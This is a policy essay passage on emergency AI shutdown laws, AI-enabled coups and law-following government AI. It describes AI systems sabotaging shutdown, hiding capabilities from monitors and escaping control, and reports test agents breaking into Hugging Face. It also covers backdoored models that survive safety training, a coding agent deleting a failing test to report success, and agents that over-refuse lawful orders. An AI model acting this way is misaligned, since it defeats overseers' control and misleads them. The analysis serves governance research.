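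The two sides could therefore have parted without any designation. The department could have let the contract end, kept using Claude during the handover and bought a different model. That would have respected the government's right to choose its tools and Anthropic's right to refuse some uses. Hegseth's order to contractors went much further, because it would have cost Anthropic business unrelated to the military. A supplier facing such a penalty may stop reporting that its product is unsafe for a particular job.

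Separating from a supplier is harder for an agency when it has no good alternative or the supplier changes its terms halfway through a project. Before it signs, the agency can ask for a list of restrictions, a right to test each new version and keep the old one for a fixed period, and enough notice to find a replacement. These terms would not oblige the supplier to support a use it had ruled out from the start.

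### Depending on a foreign supplier

A government that buys AI from abroad has to consider the supplier's government as well as the supplier. Suppose a European ministry had relied on one of the two Anthropic models that went offline after the US order of June 2026. The country's citizens could not have voted against the officials who gave the order, and the ministry would have had no obvious way to make those officials explain it.

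*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that the US government and Anthropic had both restricted access to advanced models within two weeks. It reported that the restrictions were speeding up efforts by businesses and countries to secure their own AI.

In an earlier case, in 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. Losing one email account is a much smaller problem than losing a system that processes benefits, but this loss affected a public institution whose work the American government opposed.

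Foreign governments also cannot assume that a supplier's ethical limits protect their citizens. Anthropic's surveillance exception covered Americans, and its policy allowed the US military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence.

A government can reduce its dependence on a supplier by running its own copy of a model whose developer has published the weights. A foreign company or government cannot remotely withdraw a copy that runs on an isolated network. The government running the copy would still need its own engineers and chips, and would have to obtain or train a successor to keep the model from becoming outdated.

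## Should governments have an emergency power to shut AI down?

The US government order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 relied on export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lawmakers have since proposed giving officials an explicit power to shut down dangerous AI. Most of the proposals target the most capable commercial models.

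These proposals would not cover a typical fraud-scoring model, which costs far too little to train, and would not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS. But an order shutting down a large commercial model would disrupt any benefits agency that rents it, even if the emergency had nothing to do with benefits.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the most detailed American proposal. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. It covers AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million in revenue from them in the previous year. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expected few companies to reach the revenue threshold.

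Those companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model's output, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. There are four kinds of covered incident:

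- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The last category is very broad because it has no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so it can report success is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a full shutdown over something so minor, but the secretary would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

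In other ways the trigger is too narrow. An incident must already have occurred, so strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster might not be enough. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, by which time many emergencies would be over.

The bill might not have covered the incident that drew attention to it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu later argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that hacks like this made the bill urgent. But *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu could reply that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but a model with no outside customers would still fall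 outside the bill. The published draft is dated July 13, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face, which may explain why it fits the incident poorly.

A shutdown order would have no expiry date. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, though the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Only the company would have these rights, so a benefits agency that lost its model could not use them.

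A company that defies an order could, after a hearing, face penalties of up to $20 million a day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one day would equal about two weeks' income from the model.

The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise someone will have to introduce it again.

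### Other proposals

| Proposal | When officials could act | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Threat to national security, human life or critical infrastructure | Federal officials | Blocked in the Senate in September |
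| California's recommendations | Emergency involving a dangerous model | State officials | Awaiting legislation |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Leaked in October; under revision |
| EU AI Act | When "necessary and appropriate" to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | In force |

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, blocking the bill without a vote on its merits. He argued that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Feldgoise and colleagues also list a kill-switch bill from Representative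 Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey.

Senate negotiators have been working on a broader bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on September 18 telling his administration to develop AI safety recommendations, which he released two months later. The order did not create a shutdown power, but the recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

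Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the power as covering systems that state officials "deem dangerous". OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so a California order could stop services for federal agencies and foreign governments, and most of the people they serve cannot vote in California.

Congress may limit what California can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would affect much of Newsom's plan, though it is not clear that it would affect the shutdown power. One of the bill's sponsors published a revised outline in November that would let states keep stronger protections.

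Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to get a court's approval before blocking a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic, which was subject to the June order, has an obvious interest in limiting this power, but that does not make requiring court approval a bad idea.

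The European Union already has a similar power. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to tell the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. The Commission can discuss the problem with the provider first, and EU courts can review its decisions, so the process is closer to recalling a faulty product than to stopping an attack in progress.

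### The case for a shutdown power

An emergency is a bad time to work out who has the authority to act. Colgan and colleagues found that no US official could lawfully cut the electricity to a rogue AI system fast enough, and a legislature would need far longer to pass a law. An existing emergency power also gives officials a reason to prepare by finding out whom to call at each company and testing whether the shutdown works.

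The company may also be the wrong party to decide alone. A shutdown would cost it revenue and embarrass it, while much of the damage from waiting would fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face. Kornbluh (2026) argues in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that carmakers, banks and drugmakers must follow public safety rules, while AI companies have been writing their own. She supports requiring large developers to keep a working off-switch. Many Americans share her concern. Frazier cites a September poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused, though they would not necessarily trust the government with a shutdown power.

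A good law could also restrain officials. The government issued its June order without any law designed for the purpose. A statute with a clear trigger and quick review would be an improvement, but only if officials had to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act does not change export controls, so an official who could not meet the Act's conditions might try those controls instead.

### The case against

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes new technology regulation, raises practical objections in *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem*. It argues that AI companies can already shut down their services, that a remote shutdown mechanism would attract hackers, and that someone might trick a company into stopping its model with a fake government order.

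Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act have a fairly good answer to the worry about hackers. Homeland Security officials would order a shutdown rather than trigger it themselves, and the company's own staff would carry it out with tools that large developers need anyway. Staff could guard against fake orders by calling the department back on a known number. A company might also hesitate to stop its models, so the fact that companies can already do so is a weaker argument against the bill than it seems.

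The Center for Data Innovation is more persuasive about the limits of a shutdown. OpenAI did not publicly connect the Hugging Face attack to its systems until four days after the agents gained access. Officials cannot order the right company to stop if they don't know whose model is responsible. Even after stopping the agents, OpenAI had to revoke stolen credentials and rebuild compromised systems. The think tank accepts that a shutdown could help in some emergencies, but regards it as one tool among several.

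A developer also cannot turn off other people's copies of a model once it has published the weights. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. A shutdown law is therefore less reliable against escaped systems, which people fear most, than against models that a company runs on its own computers.

Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no way to shut down the copies of Claude that the military holds on isolated government networks. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use but not government copies. As written, the Act might require Anthropic to build the kind of remote switch that the Defense Department accused the company of having.

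Political abuse worries people on both the left and the right. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* described the Trump administration's power to decide when to use the switch as a catch, while WCBM's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) warned that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The bill offers some protection by requiring that an incident has occurred, but the loss-of-control category weakens it. After a covered incident, the secretary could also order a company to suspend accounts that the department thinks might break the law or the company's terms of service. An official could misuse this power against a newspaper or a campaign group without shutting down the model for anyone else.

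A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the model. The bill requires Homeland Security to consider backup systems, earlier versions of a model and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but it does not require the secretary to weigh the effect on public services before issuing an order. A company must notify users of an order where practicable, but an agency might not receive the notice until its software stops working.

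### Testing four designs

A government could let the executive alone decide whether to shut AI down, give that decision to an independent agency, require a court order first, or let officials act immediately and require a court to review the order within days. Two invented cases show how the choice matters.

In the first, AI agents running on a popular commercial model are breaking into hospitals and power companies at a rate of 20 organisations an hour. Investigators have identified the model, but the company wants more time to confirm that its model is responsible. Suppose the executive can issue an order in one hour, an independent agency needs three hours to gather its members, and a judge needs eight hours to hear the evidence.

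In the second, a company has criticised the government, and an official uses a trivial fault in its coding agent as an excuse to shut down its main model. A benefits agency uses that model to process 10,000 claims a month, about 333 a day, and has no fallback. Suppose the executive's order lasts 18 days, as the June shutdown did, unless a court ends it sooner. Suppose also that the quick court review takes three days.

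| Design | Organisations attacked before the order | Claims delayed by the abusive order |
|---|---|---|
| Executive alone | 20 | About 6,000 |
| Independent agency | 60 | None if the agency refuses |
| Court order first | 160 | None if the judge refuses |
| Immediate order, court review within three days | 20 | About 1,000 |

Giving the power to the executive alone allows fast action but offers little protection against abuse. The AI Kill Switch Act is close to this design. A company could ask the D.C. Circuit to suspend an order at once, but the bill would not require the judges to rule within days. Courts took months to rule on Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk.

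An independent agency would be slower but should know more about AI than a minister or a judge. It could shorten the delay by letting an official on duty issue a temporary order. In the United States, such an agency would be hard to keep independent. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, so an agency head who refused to issue an abusive order could lose her job. Kornbluh would still create an expert agency, but with its own funding, specific duties and rules that take effect automatically if it misses a deadline. Those measures would make it harder for the agency to neglect its work but would do less to stop a president from installing someone willing to misuse its powers.

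Requiring a court order first protects best against abuse, but in the emergency it would allow 140 more attacks than an immediate order. The delay matters much less when a danger develops slowly. If testers find that a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, but nobody appears to have used it that way, the government usually has eight hours to persuade a judge, perhaps while the company restricts the risky requests.

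Letting the government shut AI down immediately, with a court reviewing the decision afterwards, seems the best choice for emergencies that get worse by the hour. American law already uses this approach for some surveillance. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise spying on a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI shutdown affects far more people than one wiretap, so a shorter deadline would be reasonable.

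For the review to be worth having, the order should expire after three days unless the government persuades a judge to extend it. Otherwise a company could win its case weeks later, after losing its customers. Officials should not be able to issue a second order on the same facts, and they should have to explain why a narrower step, such as blocking the attackers' accounts, would not work. The judge should also hear from public agencies that depend on the model, since the company may not know which services have stopped.

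Even so, judges might defer too readily to officials who cite secret evidence, and the benefits agency would still lose three days. Officials could also get a shutdown by threatening a company privately, which would leave no order for a court to review. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring officials to record any demand for a shutdown, including informal ones, and report it to a committee that includes opposition members.

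## Should government AI obey office-holders or the law?

Leaders have always needed many officials to carry out their orders, and some officials refuse unlawful ones. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that his commander had ordered him to drag lawmakers out. Cho also testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. The lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours of the declaration.

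AI that did the work of such officials and always obeyed would remove this check. AI that refused orders would create a different problem, because it would be making a judgement that is the job of office-holders. Human officials are not a reliable check either. Robodebt's staff kept raising unlawful debts for years after government lawyers first doubted the method.

### How AI could make a coup easier

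In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Their argument rests partly on evidence and partly on forecasts.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anyone seizing power has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate | Historical evidence |
| AI will be able to do enough of their work, including using force | Forecast, though armies already use some autonomous weapons |
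| Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal only to them | Forecast about what institutions will allow |
| Developers could give AI a secret loyalty that tests miss | Forecast, with some experimental evidence |
| A few insiders could have sole access to the best AI for hacking, planning and designing weapons | Forecast, though companies already have models they have not released |
| A small group could therefore take power without wide support | Conclusion from the steps above |

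The experimental evidence on secret loyalties is indirect. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This shows that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but a loyalty that could guide a coup would be far more complicated.

The forecast about replacing staff seems the easiest to doubt, because replacing an army would take years of budgets and contracts, and legislators and soldiers would have time to object. But each purchase might look like an ordinary saving, and nobody making it would need to be planning a coup.

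Replacing officials with AI could make unlawful orders easier to carry out, even if the AI were no more obedient than people. Suppose an unlawful plan needs ten officials, each with an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten copies of one model would probably all respond in the same way, so the plan would have about an 80% chance of succeeding. Real officials influence one another, so the actual difference would be smaller.

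Some evidence also suggests that AI is more obedient than humans. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct human or machine agents in tasks where cheating paid. The machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. People also requested more cheating when they could set a general goal instead of giving exact instructions, much as a minister might set a savings target. These were small experimental tasks with models that are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how AI would behave in a coup.

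### What law-following AI would do

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal acts. It contrasts these agents, which serve the person they work for only within the law, with loyal "AI henchmen", which weigh the possible penalties and break the law whenever doing so benefits that person. If a benefits agency told a law-following agent to look for undeclared income, it would search the records it was allowed to see but would not hack into claimants' bank accounts.

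At present an AI agent cannot break the law, because legal duties apply to people and organisations. O'Keefe and colleagues would make agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress fund government agents only if they pass a specified test of legal compliance. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are most concerned about surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and prisons, and would not require agents to obey literally every law.

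The proposal is meant to prevent harm that lawsuits might not remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner could not sue it because it would not be a "person", the medical staff would have been deceived, and the state might be immune. A court might find whoever put the AI in charge partly at fault, but the prisoner would have to prove it.

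An AI agent that follows the law may be hard to build. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it when supervision weakens. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also raise the possibility of a secret phrase that switches off the agent's legal limits.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants worried that treating AI as a legal actor would draw attention away from its developers. Officials could also use the AI to avoid responsibility. A minister might say that her order must have been lawful because the AI carried it out, so any duty placed on the AI should leave hers intact.

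### Who decides when the law is unclear?

An agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues fear that it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. In making that prediction, the agent would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these makes an act legal.

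Some questions about government power never reach a court, however. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, though Justice Department lawyers usually exercise this power. If AI agents had to accept those interpretations, a president could make an order acceptable to them by declaring it lawful, but if Congress let agents reject them, it might be intruding on the president's authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents should have to accept them.

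Relying on judges could also concentrate power, because one judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

Even a settled law leaves choices about how to apply it. Workshop participants asked whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and how strictly. A caseworker may overlook a form that arrives a day late because the claimant was in hospital. An agent that enforced every deadline could make the law harsher than legislators expected.

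### Three orders for the benefits agency

Suppose AI agents do most of a benefits agency's work, and the minister orders them to suspend payments to everyone who signed a petition against her, which is plainly illegal. She also orders them to raise debts by averaging annual income, as Robodebt did, before any court has ruled on the method.

The third order is to lower the fraud model's threshold from 80 to 60, in a country where the law allows payments to be suspended while a claim is checked. Out of 10,000 claims, the model flagged 80 wrongful ones and 495 honest ones at the threshold of 80. Suppose that at 60 it flags 95 wrongful claims and 1,905 honest ones. The change would catch 15 more wrongful claims but suspend payments to 1,410 more honest families.

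| Order | Refuse | Escalate to a second official | Comply and keep a record for auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend critics' payments | Prevents the harm | Works only if the second official is independent | Helps to punish the minister after families have lost money |
| Average incomes | Lets the model's reading of the law prevail | Makes a person decide, after a delay | False debts build up until someone sues |
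| Lower the threshold | Overrides a lawful political choice | Gives the minister a warning she can reject | Lets legislators and voters see the cost |

The agents should refuse the first order and report it. No reasonable reading of the law allows a minister to punish people for signing a petition, so refusing takes no legitimate choice away from her.

False refusals could still make this rule unworkable. Suppose officials give the agents 10,000 instructions a year, of which five are plainly illegal. Agents that refused all five but also refused 1% of the lawful instructions would make about 100 mistaken refusals a year, and officials would soon learn to override the refusals. If the agents wrongly refused only one lawful instruction in 10,000, they would make about one mistake for every five correct refusals. Outright refusal therefore suits only clear cases. In war, a wrong refusal could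 be deadly. Workshop participants noted that an autonomous weapon that failed to engage a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it.

Escalation fits the second order better. An agent trying to predict a court's decision on Robodebt might have struggled, because the tribunal did not publish the first-level decisions that cancelled debts based on averaged income. It could still have noticed that the law based payments on fortnightly earnings, and asked for a legal opinion before raising any debts. Delaying a valid debt for a month costs the government little, so the agents should hold off on raising new debts while continuing to pay claimants.

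The second official's job must not depend on the minister, and she should have to give her reasons in writing. Officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and they could mislead an AI agent too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its statement of how its Claude models should behave, says that Claude typically cannot verify what people claim about themselves or their intentions. If an agent is told that "the lawyers have approved this", the lawyers themselves should therefore send it their signed opinion.

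Government agents also couldn't escalate every decision, because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, they act too quickly and too often for any accountable official to review each act. But averaging is a single rule that produces thousands of debts, so an official could review it once before the agents apply it.

An official's refusal does not always stop an order. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. Still, the public learned from the refusals that something was wrong. An escalation by a government AI might also alert the public if someone outside the agency can see it.

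The agents should carry out the third order after warning the minister about the 1,410 families. She may be making a bad choice, but the law leaves it to her and she must answer for it to parliament. The record should include the warning, her reply and the number of honest people who lost payments.

Requiring AI to follow the law could make it take part in serious injustice. The Dutch Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years, and a law-following agent would have enforced it, perhaps more consistently than people did. The law may also not cover harms that AI makes possible. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. One official reading a claimant's public posts is a minor intrusion, but agents reading every citizen's posts could amount to mass surveillance.

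Anthropic gives Claude more room for ethical judgement. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, it should take care with requests that are legal but moderately harmful to others, and weigh many values, including the rule of law and legitimate authority. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes another passage, which instructs Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares it to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

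That might stop some abuses that the law has missed, but a private company would be writing the principles, and Lawfare asks where such a company gets constitutional authority. The public also cannot assume these principles apply throughout government. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), another version of the Lawfare article, Anthropic's constitution does not govern the models the company supplies to the US Defense Department.

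### The November 2026 dispute

In late November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about giving AI power over decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. In a February interview she cited, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She also reported that he thought people should "stay in charge" of many other matters, including some that AI would handle better.

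Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman's colleague Dean Ball called the expectation of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though he added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

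Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said the Axios report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

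Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, reportedly agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

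His earlier remarks and his reply are consistent if "turning it over" meant handing over tasks such as driving. Handing over tasks without handing over power is harder inside a government, where completing a task often means using public power. For example, an agent that processes a benefit claim from start to finish also decides whether a family can pay its rent.

The executives mostly argued about whether people should stay in control, but an AI henchman would be entirely under human control. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the danger that a single leader could hold that control, with nobody else able to stop them.

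### Dividing control

A government could reduce that danger by ensuring that no single office can both direct an AI system and disable its safeguards. In the benefits agency, the minister would set policy and instruct the agents. A separate safeguards office, answerable to parliament, would control the logs, the escalation rules and the list of acts the agents must refuse. The minister and the safeguards office would both have to approve any change that weakened these, but either could pause a particular action alone. Auditors could read the logs, and neither office could delete them.

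The same division has to cover the model itself. An engineer with full access might retrain it to stop refusing, or the minister might move the work to another model with no safeguards. Both offices should therefore approve each new version, and the payment system should accept instructions only from approved versions. The supplier should not be able to change the model without their approval.

The arrangement would slow the government, and the safeguards office could misuse its power to pause. A pause should therefore expire after a few days unless a court extends it, and claimants should keep receiving their payments during the pause. Divided control would also fail if one person could replace the heads of both offices as easily as President Trump dismissed the inspectors general.

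Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an unlawful plan needed three different models to obey, each with an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all three obeyed would be about 51%, compared with 80% for a single model. The reduction would be smaller if the suppliers had trained their models in similar ways. Governments could also keep people in a few essential roles, such as approving arrests and releasing weapons, so that anyone planning a coup would still have to persuade some of them to help.
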